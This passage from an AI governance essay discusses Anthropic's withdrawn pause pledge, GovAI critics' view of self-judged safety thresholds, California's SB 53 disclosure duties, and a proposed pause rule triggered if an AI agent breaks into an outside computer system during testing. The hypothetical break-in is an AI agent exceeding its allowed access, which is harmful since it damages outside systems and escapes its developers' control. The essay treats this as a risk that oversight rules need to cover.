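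Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent governments a strong signal, and other companies might now weaken their own promises. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think that admitting this was better than keeping a promise it wouldn't honor. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. An if-then agreement is therefore safer if someone other than the company decides whether the condition has been met.

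Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In April it added that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports but objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

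They also argued that if the problem is that no company can stop alone without losing too much, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei did so in November by asking for a law. He didn't state his premise that voluntary standards would not be enough, but it fits what his company had said publicly nine months earlier about the limits of acting alone.

### What has become law

We can use California's SB 53 to check which of these agreements can survive. Anthropic lists it, along with New York's RAISE Act and a European code of practice, among the rules that require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund say that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on such risks. These requirements are close to the transparency that Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor both support. But we can't tell from the law's passage why each legislator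 voted for it, so it doesn't prove that people with opposed premises supported it.

Anthropic could withdraw its pause pledge by itself, but it couldn't withdraw from its legal duty to publish under SB 53, and it keeps a separate document to comply with such laws. But the law requires less than the pledge did, because a developer whose published plan contains no pause could report a high risk and carry on. In the loss table, if AI came early, disclosure without a trigger would therefore reduce the loss much less than audits would.

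Amodei and Huang could try a conditional agreement with a more visible trigger. For example, if an AI agent broke into an outside computer system during training or testing, its developer would have to stop running that model with access to tools until outside evaluators confirmed that the fault was fixed. Neither man has proposed this wording, but Huang has said that companies should pause if they feel out of control, and Amodei wants outside evaluators. The rule will seldom apply if Huang is right that enough testing keeps fast companies safe, and it will often slow companies down if Amodei is right.

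Evaluators could confirm a break-in more easily than a capability, since the victim may have records of it. But the rule would take effect only after an attack, and Amodei fears that a future attack could be too large to contain. Huang said in September that no new laws were needed, so he might accept the rule only as a voluntary standard. He and Amodei would then have to write down what a company should do if a competitor had the same kind of incident and kept going.
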